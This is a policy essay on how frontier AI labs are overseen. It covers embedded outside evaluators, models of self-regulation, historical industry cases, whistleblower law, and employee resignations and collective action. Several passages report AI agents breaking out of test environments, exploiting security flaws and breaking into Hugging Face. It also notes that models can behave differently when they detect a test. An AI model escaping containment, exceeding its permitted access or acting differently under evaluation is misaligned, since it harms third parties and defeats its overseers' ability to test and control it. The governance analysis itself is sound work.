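OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company reported giving METR and other testers both early and final versions of o3. Such tests show what a model can do, but little about how staff use it, what they have noticed or whether they follow their own rules. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* stated that, in its early work, METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

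Access then widened. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and explained how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies also decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

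On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and again compared such evaluators to bank examiners. This access should let them look for documents that Anthropic's staff did not think, or did not want, to give them. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. METR can now publish information unless Anthropic has grounds to remove it, whereas previously information stayed private unless Anthropic released it. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

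OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their users or developers, Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they run. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, so none has a general right to inspect the company. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

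Delaying an evaluator's report can matter as much as redacting it. If an evaluator finds a serious fault a week before a release but publishes the finding two months afterward, the public learns of the danger too late to object to the release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a call for outsiders to assess training runs too. Evaluators who already work inside a lab are better placed to do that than testers who receive a finished model.

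Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. An evaluation report could reveal how to get past a safeguard or help a competitor, and evaluators can be a security risk themselves. In 2026, the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### The six tasks

Embedded evaluators help most with detection, one of the six tasks of regulation. In the earlier example of two labs, a one-in-four chance of losing 3 in customers and staff meant an expected loss of 0.75, too little to deter a breach worth 1. If evaluators raised the chance of exposure to one in two, the expected loss would be 1.5, and the lab would keep its promise without any fine. But if the breach were worth 7, the lab would break its promise even if exposure were certain, because it would lose only 3.

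Publication is an unreliable penalty because the consequences for a lab are not fixed in advance. They depend on how customers, staff and journalists react in the week an evaluator reports a breach. The trustees and the foundation can impose a real sanction by dismissing directors, but no rule obliges them to do so. The accord signed in September 2026 would at least put auditors' findings in front of a board committee.

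Boards and outside evaluators do little to improve standards or coverage. Evaluators can judge a lab against its own policy or by their own criteria, but they can't require a different policy. The attorneys general told OpenAI's directors to put the mission first but didn't define an acceptable level of risk. A lab can also choose to have neither a trust nor outside evaluators.

When restraint becomes expensive, a lab's corporate structure will probably last longer than an outside evaluator's access. Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy far more easily than it can take away the trust's share, since converting that share reportedly requires the consent of the trust and of large majorities of other stockholders. An evaluator has no such protection, because the lab chose it, sets the terms of its access and can end the arrangement. Ending it would look bad and might alarm people as much as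 a critical report would, but the lab could also let the agreement lapse or narrow its scope. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has some reason to soften its criticism.

Published reports provide some public accountability, and the elected attorneys general provide more. Trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody outside the company.

Defenders of these arrangements reasonably reply that an inspector with a warrant may not know what to ask for, while METR's staff have spent years testing these models and can now talk to the people who build them. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Governments have had trouble keeping up, as the newsletter Transformer complained in an April headline, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A lab may also speak more freely to evaluators it trusts than to officials who could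 fine it. For now, six METR employees at Anthropic may well learn more than a new government office with full legal powers would.

METR has also publicly contradicted Anthropic over whether the company's models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so evaluators chosen by a lab can evidently provide some independent scrutiny.

Still, the reply addresses who should inspect a lab and gives no reason why the lab should be free to end the inspection. A legislature could require every frontier lab to admit qualified private evaluators, bar labs from dismissing them for an unwelcome finding, and require that their reports go to an agency that can impose penalties. The bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison already work under similar rules, since a bank cannot dismiss them.

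## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Frontier labs write their own safety rules and choose who checks them. American biologists, nuclear utilities and chemical makers each did the same between 1974 and 1989 after a scare or a disaster, and researchers have had decades to study the results.

### Restraint as a way to avoid law

Companies often restrain themselves to stop a stricter law from passing. In 2000, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this. In their model, companies first decide how far to cut their pollution, and the public then decides whether to spend money and effort campaigning for a law. If companies have already cut pollution enough, a law would add too little to justify the campaign.

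Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public, and a campaign certain to win it would cost 4. To prevent the campaign, companies need to offer restraint worth slightly more than 6, because the law would then add less than the campaign costs. The public does no worse than if it had fought for the law, which would have left it with 10 − 4 = 6.

Companies restrain themselves less when the threat is weaker. If the campaign has only a 50% chance of success, companies need 0.5 × (10 − R) to be below 4, so restraint worth just over 2 is enough. If the chance falls below 40%, they can do nothing and still face no campaign. Maxwell and his colleagues found some support for the theory in American data showing that releases of toxic chemicals fell more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups.

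The bargain also works only if the restraint lasts. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep it, but a lab can loosen a policy after the campaign for a law has collapsed. Even restraint that lasts may be too weak. American electric utilities once avoided federal regulation of coal ash through a voluntary plan for managing it. In 2008, an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

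### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning.

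The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself every year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members described its enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

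King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and more polluting than others in the same business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, but the evidence that the programme itself slowed them is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although that test relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. They are more confident that membership did not speed up improvement. The industry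 as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have reported progress that the programme had not caused.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried harder to separate the effect of Responsible Care from the effect of which kinds of company joined it. One of their methods used the characteristics of a company's other plants. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join Responsible Care, but it would not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Any change in pollution at the Louisiana plant is then more likely to come from the programme.

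A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that membership in the self-regulation programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled roughly four years of reductions. An earlier version of the study, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found increases of 7–9%, and only in some tests. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

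*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimates that membership in Responsible Care cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A different method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. The programme probably did better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while a steady release mostly harms neighbours, who may not notice it. If labs behave the same way, they will take more care to prevent the theft of their models than harms that fall mainly on strangers.

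The programme changed after these criticisms. The industry replied to King and Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002). Certification by an outside auditor became mandatory in 2005. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says more than 250 companies have their headquarters and plants audited and renew their certificates every three years. King has since written in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research helped the programme "achieve its promise".

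Later studies are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. This may be because the auditors confirm that a company has a system for improving its performance but don't require any particular level of emissions. The auditors promised in the September 2026 accord could have the same problem, since the labs' standards are internal.

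### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards but also told the industry to set and police its own. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects every American nuclear site about every two years. Around 2010, there were 66 sites, run by 26 utilities. Each inspection team has 20 people. About a third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks at the site and watches, among other things, how operators handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can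 hire experts whom a government agency often cannot afford.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each nuclear site from 1 to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president reveals the grades to the chief executives in a private room, and any executive whose plant received a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown. The utilities' mutual insurer charges well-graded plants less and would probably drop a utility that left INPO. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance.

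The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them, backs up the nuclear industry's own regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In the mid-1980s, INPO's inspectors repeatedly reported safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it. INPO's criticism helped remove several top executives, but only after the NRC had closed the plant.

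*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes it as a surprising success. Over three decades, plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and workers' collective radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of what it had been. The NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement INPO caused. King and Lenox attribute INPO's advantage over Responsible Care partly to the nuclear industry having fewer companies and weaker competition, and partly to the threat of action by the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

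Even Ellis, a former head of INPO, described self-regulation in a presentation as "not perfect and not sufficient". In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid. Greenpeace has criticised INPO for failing to prevent this near miss and for its lack of public transparency. The NRC did no better, as it had placed Davis-Besse in its top performance category shortly beforehand. INPO's secrecy is harder to excuse. It spent nine years in litigation to keep its plant reports private. In 1985, an industry-commissioned review recommended naming the best and worst plants, the only one of its recommendations that the industry rejected.

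### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

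About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that increased with the risk, including better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Researchers would continue to postpone a few experiments. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that courts could hold them liable for accidents.

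These recommendations gained force in June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued similar rules for the research it funded. Institutions had to set up biosafety committees, and researchers who broke the rules could lose their grants. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval, and he lost some of his federal funding as a result.

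Scientists followed the rules even when doing so was inconvenient. In 1978, a Harvard group racing to produce human insulin in bacteria took its work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because the work required the highest level of containment. The group lost to a team working with Genentech, a new private company. That team had built the gene chemically, which let it avoid the restrictions. The NIH's conditions made the Harvard scientists accept a burdensome rule, but they did not cover all of the group's competitors.

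The NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none. Asilomar is therefore an example of promises and funding conditions taking the place of a new statute, but it was in some respects an easy case. The full moratorium lasted only seven months, began before the technique had attracted much commercial money, and concerned a danger that proved smaller than expected.

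### When organisations follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when promises of self-regulation lead to better behaviour. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were the least likely to follow through.

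Surveillance helped while explicit threats did not, perhaps because a company that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty can lose interest in keeping it once it no longer faces that penalty, whereas regular inspection continues. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Every facility they studied was already subject to a binding law, so even their favourable results concern promises that supplement law.

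*Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care from the Criminology Research Council, argues that most companies may comply voluntarily only if someone can coerce the minority that would otherwise free-ride. A trade association is poorly placed to do this, partly because antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another, as King and Lenox note. INPO could rely on an insurer and a federal agency for enforcement.

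### Whether frontier labs meet the conditions

The cases suggest that self-regulation works better when companies face a credible legal threat, are inspected, are few in number, and are harmed by one another's failures.

| Condition | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | Recombinant DNA | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal threat | Pollution laws, but nothing to enforce the codes | A regulator that can close plants | Loss of grants, and bills in Congress | Some state and foreign law, little federal law |
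| Inspection | Self-assessment | Industry teams and federal inspectors | Institutional committees | Evaluators at some labs, by agreement |
| Number of participants | At most 160 members in an industry of about 1,500 companies | 26 utilities around 2010 | Many laboratories, but one dominant American funder | A handful of leading labs, some abroad |
| Shared damage | Reputation | Reputation, insurance and compensation | Risk of outside control over research | Reputation and new rules, but rivals may gain customers |

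The legal threat is weaker for frontier labs than it was for nuclear utilities. Congress has not given any agency power over labs comparable to the NRC's power over reactors, and the president opposes regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model implies that labs could therefore forestall legislation with fairly modest promises. Some threat remains, because California already has a law and alarm about AI rose sharply in September. Labs also face pressures that the model leaves out, such as lawsuits and the loss of staff.

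The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can learn far more than anyone could from a chemical company's self-assessment. Labs have a role in choosing these evaluators, but that doesn't make them useless, since INPO's inspectors are industry insiders too. But a utility that shut INPO out would risk its insurance and attract the NRC's attention, while a lab that dismissed an evaluator would face neither consequence.

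AI evaluators have a harder job than nuclear or chemical inspectors. King and Lenox could compare pollution from different factories because the law required factories to report their releases in pounds. Nobody has an equivalent unit for the danger of an AI model, and a model can behave differently when it detects a test, which a chemical plant cannot do.

The labs are easier to coordinate because there are fewer of them. Six signed the September accord, far fewer than the utilities that belonged to INPO. But the nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, so careful ones did not lose customers to careless ones, and state regulators generally let them recover safety costs from customers. Frontier labs compete worldwide for the same customers and researchers, and Chinese developers are outside the accord.

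AI labs share only some of the damage from one another's accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, politicians proposed rules for the whole industry, so other labs had reason to want OpenAI to be more careful. But when one lab pauses after an accident, its rivals can sell to its customers, whereas a nuclear utility had little to gain from a meltdown at another company's plant.

Self-regulation can fail even among a few firms that would share the damage from one another's mistakes. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission set up a voluntary programme that largely left the biggest investment banks to assess their own risks. Only a few banks took part, and the failure of one could bring down others, but they still misjudged their mortgage investments. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

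Other differences favour the labs. A chemical company may need years to rebuild a dirty plant, while a lab can withdraw a model from its own servers almost at once and can keep detailed records of how people use it. The heads of several labs are asking for binding rules, whereas the chemical makers' association was founded to protect its members from regulation. The nuclear industry reformed only after a meltdown, and the chemical industry only after thousands of deaths, while the labs were warned by containment failures in 2026 that did much less harm.

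That advantage depends on the next failure also being small enough to learn from, which Wildeford doubts. He argues that a dam shows signs of stress before it breaks, but that it may be too late to contain a powerful AI system by the time it behaves unexpectedly. Lab inspectors would also have less time to learn than INPO, which had decades to refine its inspections of a few reactor designs.

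## Employees who warn, refuse or resign

Because they work there every day, a lab's employees often know which precautions the company skipped, and why, months before anyone outside, including evaluators, could find out. Whether they can use that knowledge to hold the lab to its commitments depends on the options open to them and what they could lose by taking each one.

### What one employee can do

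An employee who thinks the company is breaking a safety promise has five main options:

| Action | Cost to the employee | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Object inside | Managers' goodwill, perhaps a promotion | Almost nothing, unless managers act on the objection |
| Report to a regulator | Legal fees, and perhaps the job if the company learns who reported | An investigation, and penalties if it broke a law |
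| Speak publicly | The job, future offers, a possible suit for breach of confidence | Customers, recruits and political goodwill |
| Refuse a task | Reassignment or dismissal | A delay, if few others can do the work |
| Resign | Salary and shares that have not yet vested | Lost expertise, and bad publicity if the employee explains why |

Employees have limited power to stop a lab by refusing a task. Most American employers can dismiss someone who refuses a lawful instruction, and a lab can often give the task to a colleague the same day. California protects workers who refuse to break the law, but releasing a model with weak safeguards is usually legal.

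The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Each can strengthen the other. Managers, for example, listen more carefully to people who might leave. But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though shippers could switch to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched first. Public money covered the lost revenue, so the railways had little reason to improve. A lab whose most worried researchers resign could similarly lose its critics and carry on, as long as investors keep paying. Unlike a shipper who switches to lorries, though, a researcher who leaves a lab still has to live with whatever it builds. Hirschman thought that people in that position had reason to go on fighting the organisation from outside.

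The risk of retaliation can decide whether a lab keeps a promise. Suppose 20 employees know that a lab has broken a promise, and each has an independent 5% chance of telling outsiders. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, the total falls to 18%. In the earlier example of two labs, a lab gained 1 by breaking its promise and lost 3 in customers and staff if outsiders found out. With a 64% chance of exposure, its expected loss of 1.9 exceeds the gain, so it keeps the promise. With an 18% chance, the expected loss is only about 0.5, so it breaks the promise. Limiting the secret to five people works nearly as well for the lab, since even at 5% each the chance of exposure is only 23%. In practice, employees' decisions aren't independent, since one person's warning can embolden colleagues and one dismissal can silence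 many of them.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened reprint of the *New York Times* investigation, describes the emails and the executives' reply that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security protocols.

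Later warnings came from the models' behavior. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, reports that he also conceded the company needed to improve faster. Employees say in that account that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and its chief information security officer made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

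This is the best evidence from 2026 about objecting from inside a lab, and it is discouraging. The employees identified a weakness in advance and reached people with the authority to fix it, but the release schedule took priority. Still, nobody has shown that the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the agents. Journalists also look for ignored warnings after a disaster, and any warnings that OpenAI heeded would have left no disaster to investigate. OpenAI slowed its training only after the breach, when the delay probably cost it much more than extra monitoring would have in the spring.

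### What the law protects

Until 2024, OpenAI could make departing employees promise not to criticize the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop such agreements, to set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed.

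The letter's signatories also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. This is a serious problem for replacing law with commitments, because an employee who reveals that the company broke a voluntary commitment has usually revealed nothing unlawful and so has little protection. If a legislature passes fewer rules, its whistleblower laws cover less, and the employees who are supposed to enforce the commitments are more exposed.

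Companies can fill part of the gap themselves. According to the page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company issued a new internal policy on reporting violations and preventing retaliation in February 2026 and published it in March. The policy adds reporting channels and lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who are uneasy but unsure. Version 3.0 of the safety policy, introduced at the same time, dropped the promise to pause. As a result, an employee who thinks Anthropic should have paused will usually have no violation to report, even though the reporting channels have improved.

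California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by forbidding frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a breach of the statute or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Because the statute also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, reporting a breach of a framework now counts as reporting a breach of law. An employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

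But the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who writes a launch safety report would probably qualify, while many engineers who train the model would not. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Inadequate monitoring of a test might not have met that standard before the Hugging Face breach, when nobody knew what the agents would do. The law also protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, so it would not cover an essay in a magazine.

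The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors. It would protect reports of serious dangers to public safety even if no law had been broken, and would stop companies from making workers sign these rights away. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals before it. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of three AI bills more prominent than the whistleblower bill.

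The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered those reports. It protects contractors and former staff, and sometimes people who go public after the authorities fail to act. Because member states apply the directive through their own employment law, it protects staff in Dublin or Paris more than the larger number in San Francisco.

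Since Anthropic listed its shares in November, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has also protected employees who report that the company misled investors, which could include misleading them about safety.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Korbak says he got no details and nothing in writing. Wang says the company cited her access to an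 executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had tried to have removed.

OpenAI says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell who is right. The same difficulty arose in January, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that coworkers draw their own conclusions.

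The October dispute also exposes a gap in SB 53. Even if Balesni and Korbak are right about why they lost their jobs, the statute does not name METR among its recipients. An employee who reports a danger to the attorney general therefore has protection that an employee who tells an embedded evaluator may lack, even though the evaluator works inside the lab. A lab that wants its evaluators to hear bad news could promise not to punish employees for such conversations, but that promise would also be voluntary.

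In a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and to let its safety staff talk openly with those outside the company. OpenAI said it agreed. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Wang's warning about the effect on remaining staff is harder to check, because frightened employees are unlikely to say they are afraid.

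### Three resignations

Jacob Coxon announced on 7 September that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He wanted the public to believe that the people building AI really fear it could kill everyone, and that their fear was not a marketing stunt.

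His finances made him easier to believe. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, whereas others who resigned over safety had presumably kept theirs. He still held equity in OpenAI, though. The post had more than 115 million views within days. Support from two senior people who were staying at Anthropic also helped. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

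Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, and Coxon's post prompted him to explain why. Benton asked for more disclosure about how fast models are improving and how close they are to improving themselves, stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, and safety frameworks that meet minimum standards, with independent assessors to check them. He was about to join METR.

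David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches and helped draft the company's risk framework, according to a Xinhua dispatch in 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that the company's habit of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". He also argued that the failures grow with the models. He wanted layered protection like that in aviation and nuclear power, which is meant to keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

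Much changed in the following weeks, but it's hard to say how much these three caused. Five days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress and Altman promised outside evaluators wider access. But the Hugging Face breach, the July letter on pacing and OpenAI's August slowdown had all come before any of the three spoke out. Coxon probably did the most to bring the issue to people who don't follow AI. Benton came closest to getting what he asked for. Anthropic widened METR's access in October, though no outside body has set the minimum standards he wanted. OpenAI's new requirement for structured safety arguments resembles Robinson's proposal, but the company had published the idea five days before his essay.

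None of the three based his case on a particular broken promise. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what pressure would do later. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes Robinson's complaint as being about the culture, not a missing rule. Benton blamed competition and stressed that the problem was not limited to one company. Supporters of self-regulation expect staff to act when a lab breaks its commitments. These employees left because they thought a lab could keep its commitments and still be too dangerous. Their complaint was about the standard itself, and a lab's staff cannot set a standard for its rivals. Caitlin Kalinowski, by contrast, resigned from OpenAI earlier in the year over a particular agreement about its work with the Pentagon.

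### Whether to stay or leave

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) to the researchers he had trained. He grants that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes gives way to the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also distrusts the reasons people give themselves for staying, because for years he dismissed warnings about his own work so that he could keep doing it. He acknowledges an interest in the outcome because LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, needs staff.

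The usual reply is that someone less careful will take the job. Benton says many safety researchers feel trapped by this argument. The companies make the same argument about each other, and the United States makes it about China. Bengio rejects it for both companies and countries because, he says, none of them is ready to build such systems safely. The argument would also justify nearly everyone in a race in continuing, including the people whose carelessness the others fear.

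For an individual, the strength of this reply depends on the job. An employee the lab could easily replace with someone equally careful has little influence by leaving or staying, while one who is nearly irreplaceable can do a lot of good inside and a lot of damage by leaving. The reply is strongest for a safety researcher whose successor would be competent but less willing to object.

Even then, a careful person's work can both make each model safer and speed up releases. Suppose each new model carries a 2% risk of disaster if that person works on it and a 3% risk if the successor does. With the same number of releases, staying is clearly better. But suppose the careful person also solves problems that would have delayed the company, so it releases two models in a year instead of one. The risk for the year is then 1 − 0.98², or just under 4%, which is worse than the successor's 3%. The figures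 are invented, but they illustrate the main disagreement between Bengio and the people who stay, which is whether safety work mainly makes each model safer or mainly lets the company release the next one sooner.

The other argument for staying is influence. The case of Hubinger and Marks supports it, since their agreement carried more weight while they still worked at Anthropic, and as far as anyone knows they kept their jobs. The case of the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives is evidence against it. Hirschman noticed a subtler problem among officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the American government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the house dissenters, and once everyone knew what they would say, it was easy to discount. Coxon described something similar among lab employees who feel resigned, keep working and try to make their own part safe.

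Resigning has diminishing returns too. Researchers had quit over safety for years without getting nearly as much attention as Coxon did, and the tenth resignation in a season will get less. Each resignation also removes someone from the lab who might have noticed the next unmonitored test. Benton's move to METR avoids part of this loss, because METR's staff can see inside the labs without depending on them for a salary or shares. It's a good choice for someone with his skills, but only a few dozen people could make it.

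## Employees acting together

Staff collective action means employees acting jointly to change company policy, by letter, union, refusal of work or threat to quit. Supporters of self-regulation have to rely on it because one worried researcher's resignation rarely hurts a lab as much as breaking a promise can benefit it. Losing 200 researchers in the same month, however, could badly set back the lab's next model.

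### Where staff power comes from

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and to strong bargaining power, since companies were competing for a small number of skilled people. His evidence is a set of well-known cases from a hiring boom, so it can't show how much each factor contributed.

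Being hard to replace still protects some employees. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that, according to DeepMind staff, the company worries so much about losing researchers that it has had no layoffs in years. Much of what these researchers know is hard to write down, such as why a particular training run keeps failing, and methods change so fast that a newcomer's training may be out of date by the time it ends.

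Employees can credibly threaten to quit because rival labs are ready to hire them. But researchers who move to a rival speed up its work, so a walkout can hurt one lab without slowing frontier AI development overall.

Staff can also damage a lab's reputation with customers, politicians and recruits. One DeepMind researcher said that employees' leverage had never been very direct, and that it worked by making a controversial project too damaging to continue (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

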